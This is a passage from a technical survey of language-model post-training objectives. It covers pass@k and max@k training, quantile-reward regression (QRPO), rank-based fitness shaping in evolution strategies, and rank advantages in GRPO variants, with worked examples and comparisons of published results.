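The objective is highest at p = 1 for every k, so a model that is perfect with one attempt is also perfect with 32. This means k can affect only the path training takes. Nothing in the objective preserves the model's other abilities.

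Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, examine that route. By the chain rule, the gradient of pass@k for one prompt is the gradient of p multiplied by

k · (1 − p)^(k−1)

For k = 8, this weight is 5.6 if the model solves the problem 5 percent of the time, 0.06 at 50 percent and less than one in a million at 90 percent. Training for pass@8 thus pushes the model in the same direction on each prompt as ordinary training, but gives hard prompts far more weight. InfAlign's transforms instead treat all prompts alike and change the relative weight of good, middling and poor responses to the same prompt, which requires more than two reward levels.

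The reweighting can reduce pass@1, the accuracy of a single response. Barakat and colleagues explain that all prompts share the model's parameters, so an update that helps with a hard problem may damage performance on easy ones. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for pass@8 in five runs. On held-out MATH problems, pass@8 rose by 1.65 percentage points and pass@1 fell by 2.40. The measured gradients of the two objectives conflicted from the first checkpoint after training began, which fits this explanation.

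Training for selection doesn't always lower pass@1. When Chow and colleagues trained with the verifier and 32 responses, accuracy improved at every number of responses from 1 to 32, including a rise from 22 to 26 percent with a single response. They suggest that drawing many responses during training helped the model discover better solutions. Whether pass@1 falls seems to depend on the interaction between hard and easy problems, and on how much the model still has to learn.

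### Credit for a set of responses

The pass@k objective rewards a whole set of responses, so training on it requires a rule for dividing credit among them. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) do this in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* by comparing the set's result with and without each response. When a set is scored by its best response, only that response receives an advantage, equal to its reward minus the second-highest reward. With correct-or-incorrect rewards, a set of k responses therefore provides a training signal only if exactly one of them is correct. This happens most often when the model solves the problem about once in k attempts.

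Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, reduce the noise by averaging over all sets of size k within a larger batch of n responses. A correct response receives k/n. An incorrect response receives k/n times the probability that k − 1 other responses, drawn from the rest of the batch, include a correct one. If one of eight responses is correct and k = 4, the correct response receives 0.50 and each incorrect one receives 0.21. Incorrect responses receive credit because the objective does not penalize a failed attempt when another response in the same set is correct.

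This method lets the developer choose any k up to n. With n = 16, Walder and Karkhanis trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on MATH for different values of k:

| Trained for | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 22.2% | 30.7% | 37.1% |
| k = 4 | 21.3% | 34.9% | 41.7% |
| k = 8 | 20.7% | 33.7% | 42.6% |

Each version did best on the measure it was trained for. The loss in pass@1 was small, and in another experiment, training with k = 8 for the first 1,500 steps and k = 1 afterwards avoided it. On an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, training for single responses reached only 2 percent on pass@1, while training with k = 8 reached 27 percent. An objective that allows for failed attempts can therefore improve even a model's single responses on problems it rarely solves.

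The same approach works for rewards with many levels. The objective is then max@k, the average of the highest reward among k responses, instead of pass@k. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) used the share of tests a program passes as the reward. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary GRPO. On programming contest problems, its pass@1 rose from 21.1 to 25.7 percent, but its pass@128 fell from 54.1 to 51.6 percent because the model's responses had become less varied.

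They then trained for max@k, with a correction for responses from a slightly older version of the model. Max@128 was up to 3.7 percentage points higher than with the best alternative on each of five benchmarks. On the contest problems, however, it was only 71.8 percent, compared with 71.0 percent for the untrained model. Much of the benefit there came from avoiding the damage that other training methods did.

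Max@k uses the size of the reward, which is reasonable when the reward is the share of tests passed but not when it is a reward model's arbitrary score. Replacing the scores with quantiles would solve this problem, but the objective would still differ from InfAlign's. The average of the highest quantile among k responses is the probability that the best of them beats one reference response, while InfAlign compares the model with the best of N reference responses. At the start of training, the marginal contribution for k = 4 is u⁴ − 1, which is less steep near the top than InfAlign's u⁷. A developer who wants to beat a competitor that also selects from four responses should therefore put more weight on the very best responses than one who wants to beat a single reference response.

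Later work has mostly refined these methods. *RSPO* (2025) also optimizes pass@k and max@k directly, and *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes an estimator whose advantages average to zero, which makes training more stable. The general formulation in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) allows any measure of how useful k responses are, though the paper focuses on pass@k.

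InfAlign's integrals do not cover some ways of combining responses, because the quantile of each response does not determine which answer the user receives. In majority voting, the system returns the most common answer, so a response's value depends on how many others agree with it. Tang and colleagues' method can train for this using the same comparison of results with and without each response. *SPIRAL* (2026) replaces the fixed rule with a model that reads all the responses and writes a final one, and trains both stages on the quality of that final response.

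## Regression on quantile rewards without preference pairs

With PPO, REINFORCE and GRPO, the model generates new responses during training. Many developers would rather train on stored responses, as DPO does, but DPO requires preference pairs. At NeurIPS 2025, Matrenok and colleagues presented quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), which trains on single stored responses, each with its own reward. This training requires a number that is hard to estimate with raw scores but can be computed exactly with quantile rewards.

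### The constant that pairs cancel

Rearranging the solution of the KL-regularized objective gives

r(x, y) − β log Z(x) = β log( π⋆(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The right side is β times the amount by which the optimal policy raises the response's log probability. A developer who knew the left side could calculate each stored response's target probability and train the model towards it by ordinary regression. The reward model supplies r(x, y), but Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt.

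DPO and a related method, REBEL, avoid Z(x) by taking two responses to the same prompt and subtracting one equation from the other:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log( π⋆(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π⋆(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) )

REBEL uses squared error to fit the right side to the actual difference in scores. DPO puts the right side into the Bradley-Terry formula, so it only requires knowing which response is better.

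The subtraction also removes information about whether either response is good. Even when both are worse than what the model already writes, the loss still favours one of them. As with BoNBoN's pair loss, the model can make both responses less likely and move the lost probability to text outside the dataset.

### Estimating the constant from raw scores

The sum Z(x) weights each response by its reference probability, so it is an average over reference responses:

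Z(x) = average of exp(r(x, y) / β) over y drawn from π_ref

The text of the responses matters only through their scores. Averaging over a sample of reference responses is not enough, because the exponential makes rare high scores dominate the average.

Suppose the scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and β = 0.1. The exact average of exp(10r) is then exp(50) when the mean score is zero. Nearly all of it comes from scores around 10 standard deviations above the mean, and the reference policy exceeds that level about once in 10²³ responses. The best of 100 samples scores about 2.5, so the estimate of β log Z(x) comes out near 2 instead of 5. For n samples and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the estimated log Z(x) is approximately

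√( (exp(σ²/β²) − 1) / n )

Bringing this down to 1 takes about exp(100) samples. Matrenok and colleagues put the number at roughly 10⁴⁰, though exp(100) is closer to 10⁴³.

The number is this large partly because the target policy is extreme. With these raw scores, the optimal policy has a KL divergence of 50 from the reference policy, compared with 1.3 for the quantile reward at the same β. Raising β to 0.62 would lower the raw-score divergence to 1.3, and 100 samples would then estimate log Z(x) with a standard error of about 0.35. With 100 samples, the quantile of a median response has a standard error of 0.05, which becomes 0.5 after division by β = 0.1. For normal scores and a modest target, estimating log Z(x) directly is therefore no noisier than estimating the quantile. Quantiles help more when a few scores lie far above the rest, or when the spread differs so much between prompts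 that no single β suits them all.

Others have tried to learn or approximate the constant. Direct reward optimization (DRO) trains a second network to predict β log Z(x) for each prompt, alongside the language model. Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, criticize this joint training as unstable and replace the second network with a sum over the stored responses to the prompt:

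Ẑ(x) = sum of π_ref(yⱼ | x) · exp(r(x, yⱼ) / β) over the stored responses yⱼ

Summing the normalizing constant over only the stored responses omits nearly every response the reference policy could generate. The regression's target probabilities then add up to 1 over the stored responses, which leaves no probability for any other response. If a prompt has only one stored response, the reward cancels and the target probability is 1, however bad the response is.

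Faye and colleagues tested the method on Flan-T5 models with 77 million to 2.85 billion parameters. It beat DRO in 83 to 85 percent of comparisons with one language model as judge and in 65 to 75 percent with another. Much larger models wrote many of the training responses, which came from UltraFeedback, so imitation may account for a good part of the gain.

### An exact constant and a squared error

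Replacing r with the quantile reward u removes the estimation problem for Z(x), because reference quantiles are uniform between 0 and 1:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β( exp(1/β) − 1 )

The constant is the same for every prompt. At β = 0.1 it is about 2,203, and β log Z is 0.77. Matrenok and colleagues train the model to minimize the average over stored responses of

[ u(x, y) − β log Z − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]²

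In practice, β log Z is replaced with 1 + β log β, which is almost identical when β is 0.1 or less and avoids computing a very large exponential.

Each response now has a definite target, the factor exp(u/β)/Z by which training should multiply its reference probability:

| Quantile u | Target factor, β = 0.1 | Target factor, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 9.0 | 37 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 0.0045 |
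| 0.5 | 0.067 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |

At β = 0.1, a response at the top of the reference distribution should become 10 times as likely and a median response about 0.07 times as likely. A response's probability stays the same when u equals β log Z, which is the threshold of 0.77 mentioned earlier, and training raises the probability only of responses above it. This threshold is also the maximum of the KL-regularized objective, because the optimal policy has a win rate of 0.90 and a KL penalty of 0.1 × 1.30, which leaves 0.77.

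For two poor responses at quantiles 0.3 and 0.1, QRPO's targets lower the log probabilities by 4.7 and 6.7. A loss that fits only the difference between these changes is just as low if the model raises the first log probability by 2 and leaves the second unchanged.

### Why good responses can become less likely

Matrenok and colleagues tracked how training changed the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses, whose average quantiles were 0.91 and 0.45. With β = 0.1, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as the threshold predicts. With β between 0.0001 and 0.01, both became less likely. The same decline under DPO had puzzled researchers, but under QRPO it follows from the target. At β = 0.01, the threshold is 0.95, so even the average preferred response is below it.

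The best chat result came from the Llama model trained on Magpie-Air with β = 0.0003, at which the threshold is 0.998. The single reference sample made every estimated quantile 0 or 1. At the start of training, the loss pushes down a response that lost its comparison about 400 times as hard as it pushes up one that won. The model therefore learns mainly from losing responses, and its probability moves to text outside the dataset. Matrenok and colleagues report that such runs improved quickly and later deteriorated sharply. The selected Llama checkpoint came 160 steps into a pass of about 765 steps.

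With β this small, β log Z is 0.998, so setting it to 1, the highest possible quantile, would change the loss very little. In this case, the method needs the quantile only for its known upper limit, which raw scores lack.

For models that must perform many tasks, Matrenok and colleagues advise against such a small β. They prefer training in rounds, as described earlier, with a larger β and fresh responses each time. If the reward stays the same, N rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/N, because each round multiplies the probabilities by another exp(r/β). But recomputing the quantiles against each new reference policy changes the reward and moves the model further. Two such rounds at β = 0.1 make the top response 10 × 10 = 100 times as likely, compared with 20 times for a single round at β = 0.05.

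### Other transforms

Any transform Φ of the quantile has a constant that does not depend on the prompt:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(Φ(t)/β) dt

The developer needs only to check that the integral is finite, which it always is if Φ has an upper limit. Matrenok and colleagues solve it for several transforms:

| Transform Φ(u) | Constant Z |
|---|---|
| log u | β/(β + 1) |
| √u | 2β[ β + (1 − β) exp(1/β) ] |
| Score at quantile u of a standard normal curve | exp(1/(2β²)) |

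When the reward is log u and β = 1/(n − 1), the constant is 1/n, the same value found earlier for best-of-n sampling. InfAlign's exponential transforms would also work if the integral were computed numerically, so a developer could in principle train for best-of-four selection on stored responses. The normal transform gives the rewards a long right tail again and has an exact constant, but a response that beats all its reference samples has an estimated quantile of 1 and therefore an infinite reward.

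When β is small, the choice of transform should make little difference, for the same reason that log u and u are nearly equivalent rewards when n is large. Matrenok and colleagues prove that transforms that keep rising to a finite value at u = 1 converge to the same policy as β shrinks, provided the developer scales β by the transform's slope at u = 1. For √u, whose slope at that point is 1/2, β should be half as large as for u. By the same argument, training on u approximates best-of-n sampling with n = 1/β + 1, or best-of-11 at β = 0.1.

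Finite training runs may not reach that optimum. In preliminary experiments, log u did slightly worse than u, and Matrenok and colleagues leave a full comparison of transforms to future work.

If the reward has only a few possible values, the uniform formula gives impossible targets. In the earlier programming example, where the reference policy passes 10 percent of the time, passes have quantile 1 and failures 0.9. With β = 0.1, the uniform constant would make passes 10 times as likely and failures 3.7 times as likely, for a total probability of 4.3. With the directly estimated distribution recommended earlier, the constant is a sum over the two values:

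Z(x) = 0.1 · exp(1/0.1) + 0.9 · exp(0.9/0.1) ≈ 9,495

The factors become 2.3 and 0.85, which raises the pass rate from 10 to 23 percent. Matrenok and colleagues derived this version but did not test it.

### Results on chat

The main experiments compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and divides each response's log probability by its length. They used each method to train two models, Llama (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), on two datasets, Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback. The training responses came from the dataset or from the model itself, in some runs after supervised training on the preferred responses. With six such setups, three learning rates and three values of β, each method had 54 runs for every combination of model and dataset, plus nine programming runs, for a total of 225.

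ArmoRM scored the responses for QRPO and REBEL and labelled the pairs for DPO and SimPO, except for UltraFeedback's original pairs, which GPT-4 had annotated. Matrenok and colleagues chose the best checkpoint for each method on one half of the held-out prompts and measured its ArmoRM score on the other half. They then ran the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2, with these length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4:

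| | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% |

QRPO led on Llama and roughly tied with SimPO on Mistral. Each configuration had only one training run, so leads of a point or less mean little.

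SimPO had the highest average unadjusted ArmoRM score for Llama on both datasets, and DPO had the highest for Mistral on both. QRPO's advantage on Llama therefore depends partly on the adjustment for length.

### Results on programming

For LeetCode problems, the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. A typical problem had about 100 tests, and Matrenok and colleagues treated the share as continuous. They first trained the Llama model on correct solutions, then used it to generate 20 programs for each of about 2,600 problems. The pairwise methods trained on ten random pairs per problem, while QRPO used the same 20 programs individually.

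| Method | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| Original model | 20.9% |
| Supervised training on correct solutions | 18.8% |
| SimPO | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 26.1% |
| DPO | 30.2% |
| QRPO | 32.7% |

Matrenok and colleagues attribute QRPO's lead to its use of the full reward, which the other methods turn into preferences. But REBEL also uses the size of the difference in pass rates, and it did worse than DPO, which uses only the sign of that difference. QRPO's lead over DPO is also uncertain. The test set has only about 110 problems, and on the similar set used to choose checkpoints, DPO passed 31.7 percent of tests and QRPO passed 31.6 percent.

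### Length bias

Models trained on preferences often learn to write longer answers because judges tend to favour length. ArmoRM's developers trained it to counteract this. Matrenok and colleagues tested whether the correction carried over to the trained models. For each response to a test prompt, they computed β log(π/π_ref), which measures how much training had favoured the response, and compared it with the response's length relative to reference responses to the same prompt.

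For the Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, DPO favoured longer responses. SimPO produced shorter responses on average but favoured the longer ones among them just as strongly. QRPO and REBEL showed no such trend. REBEL uses differences between raw scores, so the quantile transform cannot explain why both methods avoided the bias.

Matrenok and colleagues conjecture that turning ArmoRM's scores into binary preferences discards its length correction. But with one reference sample, QRPO's reward was also the binary result of comparing two ArmoRM scores, and the length bias did not return, which casts doubt on this explanation. The regression loss or the choice of comparison response may matter more than the size of the scores.

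The AlpacaEval results also complicate the finding. For Llama on UltraFeedback, the length adjustment lowered QRPO's win rate from 65.6 to 49.8 percent, which suggests that the QRPO model wrote long answers and gained from doing so. The adjustment raised DPO's win rate in the same setting from 34.3 to 39.4 percent.

### Use in the Apertus models

*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on open Swiss language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, describes using QRPO at a larger scale. The developers chose a length-normalized version and sampled ten reference responses per prompt, which they used both as training data and to estimate the quantiles. The best of the ten therefore always has an estimated quantile of 1. The Swiss AI Initiative supported both QRPO and Apertus, so the choice of QRPO is not an independent endorsement.

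*Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the developers returned to DPO for the next generation. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model with online DPO, in which the model writes new responses during training and a judge model labels them. They trained the 70-billion-parameter model on stored pairs first and then online. A developer who can generate responses throughout training has less need for QRPO's ability to learn from stored ones. The QRPO loss also accepts newly generated responses, but Matrenok and colleagues tested it only on stored data and left a comparison with GRPO to future work.

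## Rank-based scoring in evolution strategies

Replacing scores with ranks is standard in evolution strategies, and the practice long predates chat models. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) traces this family of optimization methods to Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel in the 1960s and 1970s. An evolution strategy searches for a good set of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. It needs no derivatives, only a measure of how good any given set is, called the set's fitness.

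Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used a simple version to train networks that play Atari games and control simulated robots. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw N random perturbations ε₁, …, ε_N of the current parameter vector θ.
2. Measure the fitness F_i of each perturbed vector θ + σε_i, where σ sets the size of the perturbations.
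3. Move θ towards the perturbations that did well: θ ← θ + α · (1/(Nσ)) · Σ F_i ε_i, where α is the learning rate.

*Center-of-Mass Interpretation of Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes each perturbed vector as a particle whose mass is its fitness, with θ moving towards the centre of mass. The perturbed vectors are drawn from what is called the search distribution. Salimans and colleagues move only its centre, while other evolution strategies also adjust its width and shape.

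### From ranks to weights

If an evolution strategy weights samples by their raw fitness, one very large value can dominate the update. According to *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012), extreme fitness values distort the update and can make the search settle too early or become numerically unstable. The usual remedy, fitness shaping, replaces each fitness value F_i with a weight that depends only on its rank in the population.

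The best-known rank weights belong to CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, gives the default for the member ranked i, where rank 1 is the best:

w_i ∝ ln((N + 1)/2) − ln i, for the better half of the population

The new centre is the weighted average of the better half of the candidates, with weights that add up to 1. The worse half does not affect the centre, but since 2016 it has had negative weights in the step that adapts the shape of the search distribution.

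Wierstra and colleagues use a close relative, which they call utilities:

u_i = max(0, ln(N/2 + 1) − ln i) / (sum of the same expression over all ranks) − 1/N

Subtracting 1/N makes the utilities add up to zero, so poor members push the centre away. Salimans and colleagues also apply a rank transformation. The version usually associated with their work, centered ranks, spaces the weights evenly. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *EA4LLM*, write it as

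w = 2 · rank/(N − 1) − 1

where the rank runs from 0 for the worst member to N − 1 for the best.

### A population of six with one outlier

Suppose θ is a single number and a population of six has these results:

| Perturbation | −1.5 | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 10 | 60 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |

Fitness rises steadily to the right, except that the second member scores 60 instead of the 11 that would fit the trend. The next table shows the resulting step for σ = 1 and α = 1 when that member scores 11, 60 or 6,000. "Standardized" means subtracting the population's mean fitness and dividing by its standard deviation.

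| Weights | No outlier (11) | Outlier of 60 | Outlier of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw fitness | +1.75 | −5.60 | −897 |
| Standardized fitness | +1.02 | −0.32 | −0.40 |
| Centered ranks | +0.70 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Utilities of Wierstra and colleagues | +1.18 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| CMA-ES | +1.24 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

With raw fitness, the outlier reverses the step, and a larger outlier produces a larger step in the wrong direction. Standardizing corrects the step's size but not its direction. Under all three rank schemes, an outlier of 6,000 has no more effect than one of 60.

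The outlier still ranks as the best member of the population. In CMA-ES, the best of six has 64 percent of the weight, enough to turn the step slightly the wrong way. A larger population reduces this influence. With 30 members, the best has 6 percent of the total weight (ignoring signs) under centered ranks and 14 percent under the utilities. Under standardization, an extreme outlier's share approaches 50 percent however large the population, because the weights sum to zero and the outlier ends up with all the positive weight.

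Wierstra and colleagues found that the exact shape of the weights was not crucial as long as they were based on ranks and never gave a worse member more weight. The CMA-ES weights emphasize differences among the best members. For a member at quantile u of a large population, the weight is proportional to −ln(2(1 − u)) in the upper half and zero below. Moving from u = 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.3 to this expression, but only 0.095 to log u, the reward that best-of-n sampling implicitly optimizes. CMA-ES therefore resembles the transforms that Balashankar and colleagues designed for selecting the best of several responses, where poor candidates can also be discarded.

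This expression would fail as a reward for language models at the usual settings, because it grows without limit as u approaches 1 and the normalizing constant of the KL-regularized objective is infinite for any β of 1 or less. In an evolution strategy, it only determines the length and direction of one step.

### Information-geometric optimization

Natural evolution strategies began as a way to raise average fitness, and their designers later added ranks for stability. In *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*, Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues (2011) build ranks into the objective itself. Their framework covers any search space and any smooth family of search distributions P_θ.

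They define a point's weight by its quantile under the current search distribution. They write the definition for minimization. For maximization, it becomes

W(x) = w( P( f(x′) ≤ f(x) ) ), with x′ drawn from the current P_θ

Here f is the objective and w is any non-decreasing function. This is a transformed quantile reward, with w as Φ and the current search distribution as the reference policy. When points tie, Ollivier and colleagues average w over the range of quantiles the tied points occupy. If w is the identity, this is the same as counting ties as half.

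Each step holds W fixed and changes θ to raise the average of W over points drawn from P_θ. If W changed with θ, this average would be the same for every θ, because a distribution's samples always have uniform quantiles under that distribution. When W is the quantile itself, the average would always be one half, which is a policy's win rate against itself. In that case, holding W fixed makes the average the win rate of the new search distribution against the current one.

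Each step follows the natural gradient, the direction that gives the largest gain for a given small KL divergence from the current distribution. The step therefore resembles KL-regularized training on quantile rewards, except that the divergence is measured from the current distribution rather than the original one. J-BOND's moving anchor works similarly.

In practice, the algorithm draws N points and estimates each quantile from the point's rank among them. Ollivier and colleagues prove that the resulting update converges to the exact one as N grows. Their proof needs more than the ordinary law of large numbers because every weight depends on the whole sample. It does not give a sample size that guarantees a good approximation.

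Replacing f with a strictly increasing function of f provably leaves the algorithm unchanged, for the same reason that rescaling leaves the quantile reward unchanged. For example, minimizing f³ produces the same search as minimizing f.

If w gives a weight of 1 to the best half of the distribution and 0 to the rest, the median of f never gets worse during the search. The same holds for other cut-offs and their corresponding quantiles. The original proof assumes infinitely many samples and infinitely small steps. *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (Akimoto and Ollivier, 2012) extends the guarantee to finite steps of size up to 1, for any objective. With a finite population, chance can still make the quantile worse.

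### What carries over to quantile rewards

The definition of the weight, its invariance and the uniform distribution of quantiles all carry over to language models. The main difference is that an evolution strategy ranks whole parameter vectors, each a complete model, once per round, while quantile rewards rank responses separately for each prompt.

The comparison distribution also changes as the search progresses. The members of an evolution strategy's population always spread over all the ranks, so their scores don't saturate as they can with a fixed reference policy. However, weights from different rounds are not comparable, since a vector with a weight of 1 in one round might come last in a later one. A fixed reference policy gives every response a permanent quantile, which is why the optimal policy has an exact formula and why regression on stored responses is possible. Methods that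 rank a model's responses within the training batch are closer to evolution strategies, because their comparison distribution also changes during training.

In the classic applications of evolution strategies, the fitness is normally the real goal, such as a game score or the distance a simulated robot walks. The best-ranked member therefore performed best, at least in that trial. A reward model only estimates quality, so a response may rank first because the model overrates it.

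### What ranks can lose

The cap protects the search from a faulty measurement but also slows its response to a real discovery. If the score of 60 in the example were genuine, using raw fitness would move the search in the right direction, while using centered ranks would move it in the wrong one.

When fitness is noisy, ranking can also change what the search optimises. Suppose one game-playing program always scores 10, while another scores 1,000 in 2 percent of games and 0 in the rest. The second has twice the average score, so it ranks higher if scores are averaged over many games before ranking. But if each program plays only one game, the first ranks higher 98 percent of the time.

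These papers support ranks more with experience than with controlled tests. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* reports that rank-based shaping worked best on various problems. Salimans and colleagues say that it removes the influence of outliers and makes the search less likely to get stuck early in a local optimum. Liu and colleagues, who trained language models with an evolution strategy, list normalization among the settings that results are sensitive to. Their software offers both standardization and ranks, but they turned ranks off in their baseline runs, and their comparisons varied the population size and the amount of evaluation data rather than the normalization.

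### Evolution strategies for language models

Recent work on fine-tuning language models mostly uses standardized scores. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied an evolution strategy to all the parameters of models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they created 30 perturbed copies of the model, had each copy answer the training prompts, and standardized the 30 rewards. They left out the rank transformation to keep the algorithm simple, but suggested it as a possible improvement.

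Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into a target value. It beat PPO and GRPO on all seven models. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy rose from 10.0 to 60.5 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for the best GRPO run. Good results with 30 copies therefore don't require ranks, at least on a task with a checkable answer. They also report less reward hacking than with reinforcement learning, but since they used no ranks, that result is not evidence for rank shaping.

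Several later papers, including *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) and *DART-ES* (2026), keep the standardized update. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses both a raw update and one divided by the standard deviation. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) describes the method of Qiu and colleagues as using "ranked weight updates", but the equations that follow use standardized scores, not ranks.

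The standard CMA-ES update depends only on fitness ranks. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Korotyshova and colleagues that uses CMA-ES to train a small set of numbers inside add-on matrices, which keeps the search space manageable. Sarkar and colleagues' own method makes populations of more than a million practical, and its basic algorithm multiplies each perturbation by its fitness rather than by a rank-based score.

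Standardization probably suffices in much of this work because the rewards limit outliers. If each answer earns between 0 and 1 and a copy's fitness is its average over a batch, no single answer can dominate. Ties are a more likely problem, since two copies may solve the same number of puzzles. Standardization gives tied copies equal weights, but the centered ranks of Liu and colleagues give them different weights because sorting places one above the other arbitrarily. When all the copies perform almost equally well, both methods magnify tiny differences, and the resulting step may be mostly noise.

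Fitness based on a reward model would bring back the problem of scale, and ranking the copies would not solve it. Take prompts A and B from the earlier example, whose reference scores run from −2.1 to −1.0 and from 3.0 to 9.0. One copy of the model scores −1.0 on A and 3.2 on B, and another scores −2.1 on A and 9.0 on B:

| | Score on A | Score on B | Average score | Quantiles | Average quantile |
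|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | −1.0 | 3.2 | 1.10 | 1 and 3/5 | 0.8 |
| Second copy | −2.1 | 9.0 | 3.45 | 1/5 and 1 | 0.6 |

The second copy has the higher average score only because scores on prompt B are more spread out. Ranking the copies by average score would still put it first. To give both prompts equal influence, a developer would have to convert each response's score to a quantile before averaging.

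## Ranking responses within the training batch

Language model training can rank responses much as evolution strategies rank parameter vectors. GRPO already samples a group of G responses to each prompt from the model being trained. A developer can sort the group by reward model score and train on each response's rank. Each response is compared with the others in its group, so the developer doesn't need to generate or store reference samples.

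Ranking within the batch compares each response with others from the current model, so the same response ranks lower as the model improves. At the start of training, a response at quantile 0.9 of the reference policy beats 6.3 of seven other responses on average. Once the model is as good as best-of-16 sampling, that response is at quantile 0.9¹⁶, or 0.19, of the model's own distribution and beats only 1.3 of the seven. Training therefore makes it more likely early on and less likely later. As in evolution strategies, ranks within a group never saturate, but they also do not measure progress.

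### Standardized scores and evenly spaced ranks

GRPO's usual advantage is the standardized score: the response's score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, leave the rest of GRPO unchanged and replace this advantage with

A_i = 2 − 4(ρ_i − 1)/(G − 1)

where ρ_i is the rank of response i, and the best response has rank 1. The best response always gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. Apart from a constant factor, these are the centered ranks of evolution strategies. Choi and colleagues chose the limits to match two standard deviations.

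Suppose a group of eight contains seven similar scores and one outlier:

| Score | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 9.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized | −0.49 | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.34 | −0.30 | −0.26 | +2.64 |
| Ranked | −2.00 | −1.43 | −0.86 | −0.29 | +0.29 | +0.86 | +1.43 | +2.00 |

The outlier raises the mean to 2.26, so the response scoring 1.6 gets a standardized advantage of −0.26, and training makes it less likely even though it beats six of the other seven. Using ranks, its advantage is +1.43. The outlier accounts for 87 percent of the sum of squared advantages under standardization and 29 percent under ranks.

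Niu, He and colleagues (2026) write in *From Absolute to Relative* that reward models are prone to such outliers. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses grows, so training always pushes the gap wider, and nothing in the loss limits the scores.

Ranks have the opposite problem when all the scores are nearly equal, because they magnify small differences. If the eight scores run from 1.000 to 1.007 in steps of 0.001, then under the Bradley-Terry formula judges would prefer the best response to the worst 50.2 percent of the time, but the rank advantages still run from −2 to 2. Standardization also magnifies the differences because it divides by a small standard deviation, giving advantages from −1.53 to 1.53. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division, which would keep all eight advantages within 0.004 of zero.

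Standardization and ranking differ more when a group contains both near-ties and a real gap. Suppose four responses score 1.000 to 1.003 and four score 2.000 to 2.003. Standardization gives the first four about −1 and the other four about +1. Ranking separates the two clusters by 0.57, the same distance as between two responses whose scores differ by 0.001.

Like centered ranks, GOPO's formula gives tied responses different advantages depending on how they happen to be sorted. This matters a great deal when the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, but hardly at all when a reward model produces decimals.

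### GOPO's experiments

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each once with GRPO and once with GOPO. Each training step used 128 prompts and eight responses per prompt. The two main tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR dataset) and answering chat prompts (UltraChat). GPT-5 compared the GRPO and GOPO models' responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the response that won most of the five criteria won the comparison.

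They report win rates for eight or ten checkpoints and three sampling temperatures. Averaging these gives GOPO the following win rates against GRPO after the same number of steps:

| Model | TL;DR | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 55.4% | 51.2% |
| 4 billion | 53.2% | 52.9% |
| 8 billion | 57.2% | 53.3% |

Individual win rates range from 46 to 62 percent, with most between 50 and 60. GOPO therefore has a modest advantage on summaries and a smaller one on chat.

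The gain in speed looks larger. GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps. For the 8-billion-parameter model on summaries, it did so at step 100 of 200. In comparisons judged by GPT-5, these early GOPO models beat the final GRPO models 50 to 53 percent of the time, so the two were about equally good by a measure independent of the reward model.

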